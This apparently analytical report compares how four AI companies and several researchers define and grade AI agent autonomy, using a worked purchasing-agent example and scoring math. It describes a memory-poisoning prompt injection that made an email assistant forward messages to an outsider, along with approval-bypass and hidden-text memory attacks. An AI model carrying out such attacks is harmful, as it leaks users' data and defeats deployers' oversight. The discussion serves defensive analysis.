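Bryan and colleagues tested this on an email assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could reply to an email, ignore it or notify its user, and it decided for itself what to store in memory and when to check its memory. The researchers first sent an email that planted an instruction to forward certain messages to an outsider. They then sent 30 test emails, ten for each of the three responses. The attack targeted the ten that called for a reply, all of which were about internal code.

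The assistant forwarded the messages in 4 of 10 cases. In the other six, it hadn't checked its memory before replying. The researchers then changed its standing instructions so that it searched its memory before responding to any email, and the success rate rose to over 80%. They give no separate count for this second test.

If $r$ is the share of emails for which the assistant consults its memory and $s$ is the chance that the attack works when it does, the overall success rate is

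$$P = r \times s$$

In the first test, $r$ was 0.4, and $s$ was 1 because the attack worked all four times the assistant looked in its memory. In the second test, the assistant looked every time, so $r$ was 1, and $s$ was above 0.8. The attack succeeded more often in the second test because the assistant used its memory more often, not because the attack was more persuasive.

Both versions of the assistant have memory under Microsoft's taxonomy, which defines it as the ability to capture and preserve information, yet one was about twice as vulnerable as the other. They differed in how often they used their memory, which could be counted from a log of memory searches without anyone's judgment. Like Anthropic's measures of autonomy, this frequency describes a particular deployment. A developer can change it by editing a few lines of instructions, and would have an ordinary reason to increase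 it, because an assistant that remembers past correspondence writes better replies.

With only ten emails, four successes are compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 74%. The ten cases also weren't independent, because they all depended on the same planted email. Newer models may resist the attack better than GPT-4o did. The result is still more convincing than the sample alone would suggest, because the researchers could see why each attempt failed.

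Agents differ not only in how often they check their memory but also in how long they keep information, how many other agents share it and who may add to it. Bryan and colleagues recommend outside validation of every memory update, which would let an agent keep its memory but stop it from deciding on its own what to remember. They found that the attack did not noticeably affect how the assistant handled unrelated emails, so a deployer who tested only ordinary work would probably have missed it.

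### Seven additions in 2026

Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026, after its red team spent twelve months attacking deployed agents. The company wrote that the evidence had confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others, but didn't identify which in its announcement. By then, agents that operate a computer through its screen had also moved from research into production, and 99 publicly cataloged vulnerabilities in software related to the Model Context Protocol had appeared in 2025.

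The revision added seven failure modes:

- compromised third-party components, such as plugins
- hijacking of an agent's goal without taking over the agent
- agents that gain privileges by lying to other agents
- deceptive images and screen content
- contamination of a single long session
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of an agent's internal design

Most of these failure modes fit one of the five capabilities. Lying between agents requires collaboration, and deceptive screens exploit observation. Disclosure of an agent's design fits none of the five well, because an agent can reveal how it works just by answering a question. Microsoft now considers such answers much more serious in an agent than in a chatbot, since they help an attacker plan the next step.

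Session contamination is a memory problem that can affect even agents without lasting memory. Material from an early step can bias the agent's reasoning many steps later, even though no single step looks suspicious. Microsoft suggests limiting how much outside content can influence one session. A deployer could state this limit as an amount of text, so it is one of the few controls in the revision with an obvious unit of measurement.

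Microsoft added seven entries to its April 2025 list within fourteen months and expects to add more, so a statute that had copied the original list would now be incomplete. The company tells developers to ask, for each failure, whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it, but it sets no passing standard for the answers. In the same announcement, however, Microsoft tells red teams to treat the seven additions as "mandatory coverage areas." Lawmakers could similarly require companies to test for named failures, which wouldn't depend on grading an agent's autonomy.

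### What an approval proves

Microsoft's red team defeated human approval more consistently than any other control. This is a problem for any definition that measures autonomy by how far an agent acts without approval, because it relies on the person's answer depending on what the agent is about to do, and a permission setting shows only that the agent will ask.

The 2025 taxonomy already contained an example with no attacker. An agent preparing to send a sensitive document to several addresses asks its user for permission to send an email, without mentioning the recipients or the contents, and the user agrees. A log would show a human in the loop, just as it would if the user had read the document and checked every address. An approval-based scale would rate the agent's autonomy equally low in both cases, although in the first the agent alone decided where to send the document.

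A better measure of supervision would be the share of harmful actions that people reject when asked. In Anthropic's experiment that share was only 13.6%, and an agent supervised that way is much closer to unsupervised than one would expect from its settings. Assessors could measure this in any deployment by planting harmful requests and counting rejections, and they would seldom disagree about the count. But the result would apply only to the people tested and the time of the test, since attention fades as prompts accumulate.

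To make approvals work better, Microsoft recommends building each approval request from the underlying tool call rather than the agent's description of its action, and breaking combined actions into parts before asking. It also recommends using fixed rules to determine when the system requests approval. If the model decides when a person should review an action, approval is part of the agent's behavior and may fail along with the rest of it.

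In the announcement, Microsoft comes closest to a graded scheme when it advises stricter approval requirements for actions that are harder to reverse or have a larger "blast radius," meaning how much a bad action could affect. Like OpenAI's ratings of tools as low, medium or high risk, this advice grades actions rather than agents. Microsoft gives no thresholds, so a deployer could count the records, people or dollars involved but would have to decide how many make an action serious.

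### The draft code of conduct

In November 2025, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* rejected the idea of an unlimited entity "with high degrees of autonomy." The phrase implies a scale of autonomy, which the company had an opportunity to define in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released in September 2026. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide model development from 2027.

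The draft's three tiers rank instructions. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the code comes first, the policies of operators (organizations that build products on Microsoft's models) second, and users' preferences third. Neither Hennis nor Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports any levels of autonomy in the draft.

Several of the draft's rules would nevertheless limit autonomy in ways that people could check. Hennis reports that autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, after which the model may not continue or restart without new authorization. This resembles the shutdown timer in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, and if the condition is a time or budget limit, a log would show whether the model obeyed. Gibson adds that a model may not expand its goals beyond what the operator requested, and that any agent it delegates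 work to must have safety limits at least as strict. Without the delegation rule, a model could pass a forbidden task to a less restricted agent.

Other rules depend on judgment. Hennis explains that a model must fail at its task if success would "meaningfully" violate the code, and two reviewers could easily disagree about which violations are meaningful. The code also covers only Microsoft's in-house models, not others that the company uses or hosts. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, includes one of the in-house models, so the code would apply to that model but not to the whole product. To find out whether the limits applied to a given feature, someone would first have to know which model was behind it.

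Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends, not as a control. That seems right, because Microsoft wasn't using the draft to train its models in September and describes it as a "north star." The rule against expanding goals also has the same difficulty as excessive agency. If an employer gave an HR agent full access and asked it to "resolve performance problems," someone would still have to decide whether dismissing an employee expanded the goal or carried it out. An agreed stopping condition wouldn't settle this, since the agent could process the dismissal in its first minute.

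## One purchasing agent described under all four documents

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy supplies such as printer toner and work gloves. Employees type in what they need, and the agent searches catalogs, compares prices, picks a supplier and places the order. The company can run it in two ways. In the approval version, the agent prepares each order and waits for an employee to approve it, and it keeps nothing from one session to the next. In the solo version, it places orders of up to $500 by itself, up to $5,000 a month, and asks about anything beyond either limit. It also keeps notes on suppliers, such as which ones deliver late. Both versions use the same model and the same ordering tool.

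Most people would call the solo version more autonomous. The two versions differ under all four companies' documents, but in a different way under each.

### OpenAI: what the agent can do, or what it may do

In the first case, the company changes only the approval setting and leaves the memory off. Three of OpenAI's four components stay the same, because the agent can buy the same goods from the same suppliers and handles a discontinued product equally well. Independent execution is harder to judge, because Shavit and colleagues define it by what a system "can" achieve with limited supervision.

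"Can" could mean ability. An agent that submits a $40 toner order after an employee's click could submit it without the click, so requiring the click doesn't change its independent execution. The rest of the paper gives this reading some support. Shavit and colleagues treat required approval as a separate practice, and their warning that fixed restrictions weaken as agenticness rises is easier to understand if restricting a system doesn't reduce its agenticness.

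Another reader could grade the system as the company runs it. The approval version can't complete any orders when nobody is there to approve them. This reader could cite the paper's example of a car with level 3 automation. A car with the same sensors and computer would get a lower level if its maker required the driver to watch the road throughout. Shavit and colleagues also describe the deployer as the party that builds and operates the larger system around a model, and an approval step seems to be part of that system.

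The two readers would run different tests. One would test both versions as deployed, and the other would first switch off the approval step and lift the limits. Suppose each test uses 100 orders, 90 of them within the solo version's limits, and nobody is available to approve any. In the first test, the approval version completes none and the solo version completes at most 90. In the second, both should do about equally well.

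I think the second reading is more useful for governance, although the first fits the word "can" better. But Shavit and colleagues note that the model developer, the deployer or the user could each impose such limits. If an approval step counts only when the deployer adds it, two identical setups could get different grades depending on who added it. A standard that borrowed this component would have to specify that it applies to the system as configured, whoever configured it.

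*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), published ten months before OpenAI's paper, offers a way around the problem. Its four characteristics of agency are underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Directness of impact concerns whether the system affects the world without a person intervening. The solo version clearly has more of it, whatever the model could do under other settings.

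Giving the purchasing agent memory barely changes how agentic it is under the 2023 definition, because none of OpenAI's components covers memory. Operating over long periods is one sign of environmental complexity, so a reader might give the agent some credit there for using a note from March to help with an order in June. Shavit and colleagues come closest to discussing memory in a monitoring question about how to catch an agent that breaks a user's "blank slate" assumption by hiding information online for a later session. The solo version keeps its notes with the company's knowledge, so it doesn't break that assumption.

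### Google: permissions and confirmations

Díaz and colleagues separate the versions by what each has permission to do. The solo version may place small orders unattended and may read and write supplier notes. Whether unattended ordering counts as a difference in powers depends on how an auditor lists powers. An auditor who lists tools would find the ordering tool in both versions and would record the approval step under human control, Google's first principle. An auditor who lists the policy engine's decisions would find "allow" for a $40 order in the solo version and "ask" in the other. The second approach fits the paper better, because Díaz and colleagues describe the engine, including its requests for confirmation, as supporting limited powers.

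The auditors might also disagree about whether the solo version is acceptable. Díaz and colleagues want explicit human confirmation for "significant financial transactions." Under their sample spending rule, a $480 printer would need confirmation, so the solo version would be too loose. But the rule is only an illustration, and a company that spends millions on supplies could reasonably consider $480 insignificant.

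Google's guidance describes memory as a way for an attack to persist. Suppose a supplier's web page contains hidden text claiming that the supplier is the company's preferred vendor, and the agent saves this as a fact. The solo version could then send the supplier small orders for weeks without anyone reviewing them. In the approval version, the false claim would disappear at the end of the session, and an employee could notice the supplier's name on each order. Lasting memory and unreviewed orders are therefore worse together than either would be alone.

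Díaz and colleagues also require strict isolation of memory between users. If each employee is a separate user, the workshop can't benefit from what the office learned about a late supplier, which defeats the purpose of the notes. If the company is the user, employees can share the notes freely. The guidance doesn't specify who counts as the user of an agent like this one.

None of Google's three principles covers adaptability. If one purchasing agent finds a sensible substitute for a discontinued cartridge and another orders one that doesn't fit, the two agents could have identical permissions, confirmations and logs.

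### Anthropic: how much a person oversees

In Anthropic's terms, the approval version has its ordering tool set to "needs approval." The solo version is harder to classify because Anthropic's three settings apply to an action, and placing an order is the same action at $5 and at $5,000. The spending limit has to be set somewhere else, such as the harness. Anthropic's examples of what a harness might contain include never submitting an expense without confirmation, which resembles the approval version, and flagging anything over a hundred dollars, which resembles the solo version. An assessor who looked only at the permission screen might see "always allow" and miss the limit.

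Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, the company would have to decide which orders are routine and which are high-stakes. Reordering toner is surely routine. A first $450 order from an unknown supplier is debatable, because the amount is small but the company has to share its payment details.

The solo version may also ask for help when it doesn't have to. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause instead of assuming. If the purchasing agent runs on such a model, it might question an order for 5,000 gloves from a team of six, even if the price is within the limit. It is unclear whether this counts as oversight, because a person gets a chance to step in only when the agent decides to ask.

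Anthropic treats memory as a privacy matter. The solo version could breach confidentiality by revealing one supplier's discount while asking another for a quote. The notes would raise that risk without making the agent more autonomous in Anthropic's sense.

### Microsoft: memory and the ability to act

Microsoft's list seems well suited to this comparison because it includes both memory and autonomy. The solo version has both, and it also observes and interacts with its environment. It doesn't collaborate with other agents, so it has four of the five capabilities.

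The approval version has two, three or four of the capabilities, depending on how strictly a reader applies the definitions of memory and autonomy. Bryan and colleagues define memory as the ability to preserve information "across both short and long terms." The approval version remembers the details of an order only while working on it, so it has memory only under a lenient reading. They define autonomy as making decisions and performing actions autonomously. The approval version chooses a supplier alone but can't buy anything alone, so it also has autonomy only under a lenient reading. A reader who is lenient on both points would record no difference between the two versions.

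Bryan and colleagues' patterns describe the approval version better, as "user collaborative," and their failure modes do distinguish the two versions. The approval version is open to human-in-the-loop bypass, and to uninformed consent if the prompt reads "Place this order?" without naming the supplier. The solo version mainly adds memory poisoning and a greater chance of excessive agency. It is also open to bypass, since it still asks about large orders. Bryan and colleagues expect a bypass to do more damage in autonomous agents, because these agents tend to request approval only for high-value items. Counting failure modes would therefore be a poor way to decide which version is riskier.

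Microsoft's 2026 advice on approvals also covers whether a purchase can be reversed, which a spending limit doesn't measure. The company using the agent can probably return a $480 printer, but not $60 worth of steel cut to order.

### How the dimensions match

The table lists the nearest equivalents. I treat Google's confirmation rules and Anthropic's human control as dimensions because the two versions differ on them, although neither company presents them that way.

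| Dimension | What it describes | Graded? | Who sets the value | Nearest equivalent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity (OpenAI) | How hard and how varied a system's goals can be | By degree, without levels | Mostly the model developer | Microsoft's evaluative pattern, loosely; none in Google's |
| Environmental complexity (OpenAI) | The settings in which a system can succeed | By degree, without levels | Model developer and deployer | Anthropic's tools and environment |
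| Adaptability (OpenAI) | How a system handles the unexpected | By degree, without levels | Mostly the model developer | None in Google's or Microsoft's; Anthropic's agents "adjust," but it doesn't grade this |
| Independent execution (OpenAI) | Reliable success with little supervision | By degree, without levels | Model developer, plus whoever sets approvals on the second reading | Microsoft's autonomy, which doesn't require success |
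| Powers (Google) | Actions an agent can take and resources it can reach | No, but a list with a maximum | Deployer, within limits the user accepts | Anthropic's tools and permissions; Microsoft's environment interaction |
| Human confirmation (Google) | Which actions wait for a person | Dollar thresholds in one example | Deployer | Anthropic's "needs approval"; a practice, not a component, in OpenAI's |
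| Human control (Anthropic) | How much a person oversees | Three settings per action, none for the whole agent | User or administrator | Google's human confirmation |
| Autonomy (Microsoft) | Whether an agent decides and acts alone | Yes or no | Whoever builds the agent | OpenAI's independent execution |
| Observation and interaction (Microsoft) | Whether an agent takes in and changes its surroundings | Yes or no | Whoever builds the agent | Google's powers |
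| Memory (Microsoft) | Whether an agent keeps information | Yes or no | Whoever builds the agent | A security risk in Google's, a privacy risk in Anthropic's; none in OpenAI's |
| Collaboration (Microsoft) | Whether an agent works with other agents | Yes or no | Whoever builds the agent | Anthropic's subagents; no component in OpenAI's |

Switching from the approval version to the solo version changes only what a deployer or user controls. The rows for goal complexity and adaptability, which depend mostly on the model developer, do not change.

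### Why a list doesn't put agents in order

The solo version acts alone more often and remembers more than the approval version, and is otherwise the same. It therefore ranks above the approval version however much weight one puts on memory or on acting alone. In general, system $x$ ranks above system $y$ without further assumptions only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one:

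$$x_i \ge y_i \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad x_j > y_j \text{ for some } j$$

If the company gives the supplier notes to the approval version and takes them away from the solo version, each agent is higher on one dimension. The list then no longer gives a ranking unless someone decides whether memory matters more than acting alone.

Longer lists of dimensions make it less likely that one of two systems scores higher on every dimension. If scores on four dimensions were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one system was higher on all four would be $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or one in eight. With ten dimensions it would be one in 512.

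Real scores tend to rise together across dimensions, so a plain list may be enough to rank many of the pairs that people care about. Presgraves's table rates six products on seven dimensions while they are in use. Of the 15 pairs of products, 12 have a clear ranking and one is an exact tie. The other two compare Claude Code with Siri and with ChatGPT. Claude Code matches or exceeds both assistants on six dimensions but is one level lower on temporal persistence, which is largely about memory between sessions. One person gave all the scores, which may have made them more alike across dimensions.

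For the other pairs, the usual remedy is to give each dimension a weight and add up. Take two other purchasing agents, which an assessor has scored from 0 to 3 on OpenAI's four components. The first drafts complicated tenders in a single procurement system and often needs help, so it gets (3, 1, 2, 1). The second reorders simple stock from many suppliers without supervision and gets (1, 2, 2, 3). An assessor who cares most about goal complexity might choose the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2):

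$$0.4(3) + 0.2(1) + 0.2(2) + 0.2(1) = 2.0$$

$$0.4(1) + 0.2(2) + 0.2(2) + 0.2(3) = 1.8$$

The first agent comes out ahead. Moving the heavy weight to independent execution, (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4), gives

$$0.2(3) + 0.2(1) + 0.2(2) + 0.4(1) = 1.6$$

$$0.2(1) + 0.2(2) + 0.2(2) + 0.4(3) = 2.2$$

and the second agent wins. Equal weights also favor the second, by 2.0 to 1.75, but choosing equal weights is a decision like any other. Nothing in Shavit and colleagues' definition supports one set of weights over another. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* counts a system as having more agency the more of its characteristics it has, "particularly in combination," which suggests that a plain sum would be wrong but doesn't supply a better formula.

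### Levels are not quantities

Even with agreed weights, the totals would have a problem because the scores are ordinal. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, explain that any relabeling that keeps the order represents the same ordinal information equally well. Suppose the assessor numbers the levels of goal complexity 0, 1, 2 and 7 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The systems and the order of the levels stay the same, but with the second set of weights, the first agent's total rises from 1.6 to 2.4, passing the second agent's 2.2.

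Security specialists already use a sum of this kind. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system for flaws in AI agents called AIVSS. It starts from a flaw's ordinary severity score on the industry's 0-to-10 scale and raises it according to ten features of the agent, including autonomy, tools and persistence (memory). The assessor scores each feature 0, 0.5 or 1. If $B$ is the flaw's ordinary score, $F$ the sum of the ten features, $T$ a multiplier for how real the threat is, and $M$ a reduction for safeguards, the result is

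$$\left(B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right) \times M$$

OWASP's rubric is more definite than anything in the four companies' documents, and it gives the two versions of the purchasing agent different scores. The approval version gets 0 for autonomy because a person is always in the loop, and 0.5 for memory that lasts one session. The solo version gets 1 for long-term memory and, for autonomy, either 1 if its orders count as "production" or 0.5 if small orders count as "non-critical." If the other eight features total 3.0 for both, the approval version scores 3.5 and the solo version scores 5.0 on the stricter "production" reading. With OWASP's default values of 0.97 for $T$ and 1 for $M$, a flaw with an ordinary score of 5.0 then rises to 6.7 in the approval version, which is in the medium band, and to 7.4 in the solo version, which is in the high band.

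Because the steps are equal, agents that pose different risks can receive the same total. An approval version with long-term memory would total 4.0, and so would an agent that forgot everything after each session but placed small orders alone, if the assessor considered those orders non-critical. A finance department worried about unauthorized spending would be unlikely to consider the two equivalent.

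OWASP warns that its final scores are ordinal and that an average of them has "no meaningful interpretation." It tells assessors to rely on severity bands and ignore small differences in decimals. The same warning applies to the ten features, which the formula adds up as if each half-point meant the same thing. The bands hide some of the resulting error, but a flaw near a boundary can still be placed in the wrong band.

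### Dollars, levels and yes-or-no answers

Combining dimensions from different documents would be harder still. The solo version's spending limit is in dollars, so $500 is five times $100. Goal complexity can at best be ranked, and Microsoft's memory dimension is either yes or no. Hedden and Nebel describe two obvious ways to combine such scales. One is to discard information from the richer scale, for example by turning dollar limits into "low," "medium" and "high." The other is to enrich the poorer scale, for example by giving each system a point for every rival it beats on a dimension.

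Under the second method, a ranking can depend on which other products are on the market. With only the two agents above, the second beats the first by 2 points to 1, because it is higher on two dimensions and lower on one. If two new agents appear, both scoring (2, 0, 2, 0), each falls between the original agents on goal complexity and below both on environmental complexity and independent execution. The first agent then has 7 points and the second 6, although neither has changed.

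These examples reflect general results. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, adapt the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, with dimensions in place of voters. If there are at least three dimensions and three objects, and scores give only an order within each dimension and aren't comparable across dimensions, no method can produce a complete and consistent ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. One option is to rank only the pairs that the dimensions agree on, as in the test above, and leave the rest unranked. Another is to follow the majority of dimensions, but this can produce a cycle. Among three agents scoring (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2), the first beats the second on two dimensions, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. A weighted sum avoids the theorem's conclusion only by assuming that levels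 on different dimensions are comparable.

Hedden and Nebel discuss a similar theorem for mixed scales, by Anna Khmelnitskaya. They conclude that it doesn't rule out overall comparisons, because it relies on too narrow an idea of measurement. That seems right, since people sensibly judge one country more democratic than another. But Hedden and Nebel don't propose a method, and they doubt that one method would suit every concept, so anyone who wants a single score for agency still has to choose and defend a method.

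*Active Inference* (2026) objects to levels of autonomy for a related reason, that they imply a single spectrum where there are several dimensions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* avoids the problem by giving each system an "agentic profile" over four graded dimensions, and uses these profiles to compare AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools and Waymo's self-driving cars. Presgraves publishes averages but also regards the separate scores as the meaningful output. A profile would probably be more useful than a total for the purchasing company, which has to decide whether to raise the $500 limit and whether to let the agent keep notes. A single number would combine the effects of the two changes.

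## Autonomy scales with defined levels, and whether raters agree on them

The usefulness of a profile of separate grades depends on how well the levels are defined, and the four companies define hardly any levels for a whole agent. Researchers have defined their own. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind grade agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington define five levels by the role left to the user. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) also defined levels, and had three researchers score the same ten systems to see whether their scores agreed.

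### Four scales and four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation. The "principal" in it is the person or group directing the agent. Three of their dimensions have a simple list of levels:

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can't perform any task |
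| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal directly | Masters one task, with no transfer to others |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Works across domains that need different abilities |
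| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many hard subgoals | Covers most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals | Covers all human cognitive tasks |

The remaining dimension is efficacy, an agent's ability to perceive and change its surroundings. A rater makes two judgments about it. One is whether the agent's impact is constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The other is whether the agent acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries (a "mediated" environment) or directly on the physical world. If each judgment counts from 1 to 3, every level in the researchers' grid follows the formula

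$$E = \text{impact} + \text{environment} - 1$$

and an agent that only observes gets 0. A robot with constrained impact on the physical world scores 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. So does a program with complete control of a simulation, although only the robot could injure anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these judgments as heuristics and expect that the weights may need adjusting. For software agents, the choice of environments is a bigger problem. An agent that moves money through a bank's interface isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a human intermediary and doesn't touch physical objects, so a rater has to settle for the least bad category.

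The researchers then placed four systems on the scales:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Three of the six pairs of systems can be ranked without weighting the dimensions. Claude ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. Waymo and Claude can't be ranked this way because Waymo is more autonomous and Claude is more general.

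AlphaGo could fit several levels of the autonomy scale. It does only one thing, which fits level 1, but it also plays a whole game without help, which could be level 4, "all tasks in certain circumstances." Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose level 3 because people still start and end the games and deal with technical problems. The level depends on what counts as a task. Because the lower levels are defined by the number of tasks a system does, the autonomy scale also overlaps with generality.

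The grade for goal complexity is just as open to interpretation. The paper explains complexity through a maze, which gets harder as the steps and choices multiply, and notes that Go has more possible variations than the universe has atoms. By that account AlphaGo should rank high, but it ranks below ChatGPT-3.5 because the levels mostly track how an agent handles subgoals, and AlphaGo has the single goal of winning.

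Lassiter and Bent object that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never define "mastery," the word on which the generality scale depends. They suggest borrowing a rule from behavioral research, which judges mastery by the percentage of correct responses and how often the learner reaches that percentage. Once someone had chosen the percentage, a tester could check whether a system had reached a given level.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned all sixteen grades themselves, so nobody knows whether other raters would agree. Disagreement would matter if an agent's level determined its oversight requirements, as they suggest. They think an agent at autonomy level 1 may need only periodic review, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. AlphaGo could plausibly fall under either set of requirements.

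### Levels set by the user's role

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement. To separate autonomy from capability, they describe five versions of one agent. All five have the same model, tools and computer, and all are asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the research, and the agent offers search terms or summaries.
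2. **Collaborator.** User and agent edit a plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and works, but regularly asks the user for preferences and expertise.
4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
5. **Observer.** The agent works alone, and the user can only watch the logs or shut it off.

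At the end, the consultant version asks the user what the report should look like, while the approver version asks the user to confirm a format it has already picked.

A developer can work out this grade before release from how the product behaves, without knowing how capable the model is. This is an advantage over Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, on which a system's level rises with the share of tasks it can handle. But the user's role is a coarse measure. The approval and solo versions of the previous section's purchasing agent both seem to belong at level 4, because in each the agent does all the planning and the employee only signs off.

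Lassiter and Bent set this scale beside three others, including one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has four levels based on whether a person must approve an action, may stop it or has no part in it. The developer survey *You Shall Not Pass!* used a fifth scale, based on who decides and who acts. The placements below seem to fit best:

| Scale | Approval version | Solo version |
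|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 0 to 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| OECD, four levels | Second-lowest | Second-highest, or highest if nobody can step in |
| *You Shall Not Pass!*, 1 to 5 | 3 | 4, or 5 if nobody can veto an order |

The approval version is near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, which grades how much of the work the user still does, and near the bottom of the OECD's, which grades who controls the last step. The scales can also use the same term differently. Level 2 is "AI as a consultant" on a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, which also appears in Lassiter and Bent's survey, but on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant, at level 3. A rule that referred to "level 3 autonomy" without naming the scale would be close to meaningless.

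### Certificates, and a test to back them

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue autonomy certificates, digital documents that set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case," an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. A government agency, a company or a nonprofit such as METR would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, though renewal might be faster for minor changes.

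Feng and colleagues have a good argument for grading autonomy this way. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent as more dangerous if it can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money. They point out that an agent that needs one click of approval to earn the same money is about as risky, so a test that only records whether the agent succeeded by itself would miss that risk.

The proposal also specifies exactly what it applies to, which most vocabularies of agency don't. But if a product lets users choose between approving every action and approving none, its certificate would have to state the highest level available, even if most users choose a lower one. Agents that let users connect new tools would be even harder to certify, because each connection changes the specification that the certificate covers.

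Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a threshold $T$, it is an observer-level agent. If not, a standby user gives approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice, then hands-on help, until the agent reaches $T$. The agent's level is set by the least user involvement it needs to reach $T$.

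An agent's level depends heavily on the choice of threshold $T$. For example, an agent might succeed on 60% of tasks alone, 75% with approvals, 85% with advice and 95% with shared work. It would be at the approver level if $T$ is 70%, the consultant level if $T$ is 80% and the collaborator level if $T$ is 90%.

The procedure also fails to separate autonomy from capability. A poor agent that never consults anyone would fail round after round until the user was doing much of the work. It would then be rated as having low autonomy, even though it would act without supervision in use. OpenAI's "independent execution" has the same flaw. Feng and colleagues present the evaluation as an early idea and don't report a trial of it.

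### Reading autonomy from source code

Cihon and colleagues looked at how developers had configured an agent without running it, which avoids the expense of a live test and the risk that the agent does damage during it. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and chose five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, describe an agent's impact, and the other three describe oversight.

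| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Runs code, so it can do almost anything |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host machine | Internet and host machine |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible, but with a limit on interactions | No limit |
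| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

For most of these, the raters could look up a setting. AutoGen's human input parameter has the values "always," "terminate" and "never," which match the three levels directly. For orchestration, they checked whether the developer had capped the number of rounds. Three researchers scored the five most popular projects built on AutoGen and five more applications that the team considered significant for other reasons.

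Their agreement statistic was Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea behind Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Let $N$ be the number of systems, $n$ the number of raters, and $n_{ij}$ the number of raters who put system $i$ at level $j$. The agreement on one system is the share of pairs of raters who match:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

With three raters, $P_i$ is 1 if all agree, 1/3 if they split two to one, and 0 if all differ. The average over all systems is $\bar{P}$. Chance agreement depends on $p_j$, the share of all ratings that went to level $j$:

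$$\bar{P}_e = \sum_j p_j^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Suppose the raters are unanimous on seven of ten applications and split two to one on the other three. Observed agreement is then $\bar{P} = (7 + 3 \times 1/3)/10 = 0.8$. If the 30 ratings are spread evenly over three levels, chance agreement is 1/3 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.70. If instead 27 of the ratings are "higher" and 3 are "middle," chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and kappa falls to −0.11, although the raters agreed just as often.

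When one level dominates, kappa can be low even if raters agree on most items. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes two raters who agree on 90 of 100 pass-or-fail verdicts but have a kappa of only 0.44, because nine verdicts in ten are passes. If every verdict were a pass, kappa would be undefined because the verdicts wouldn't vary.

### Why the most concrete attribute did worst

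Overall, the three raters reached a kappa of 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. The attributes varied widely:

| Attribute | Applications at lower / middle / higher | Fleiss' kappa | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 | 80% |
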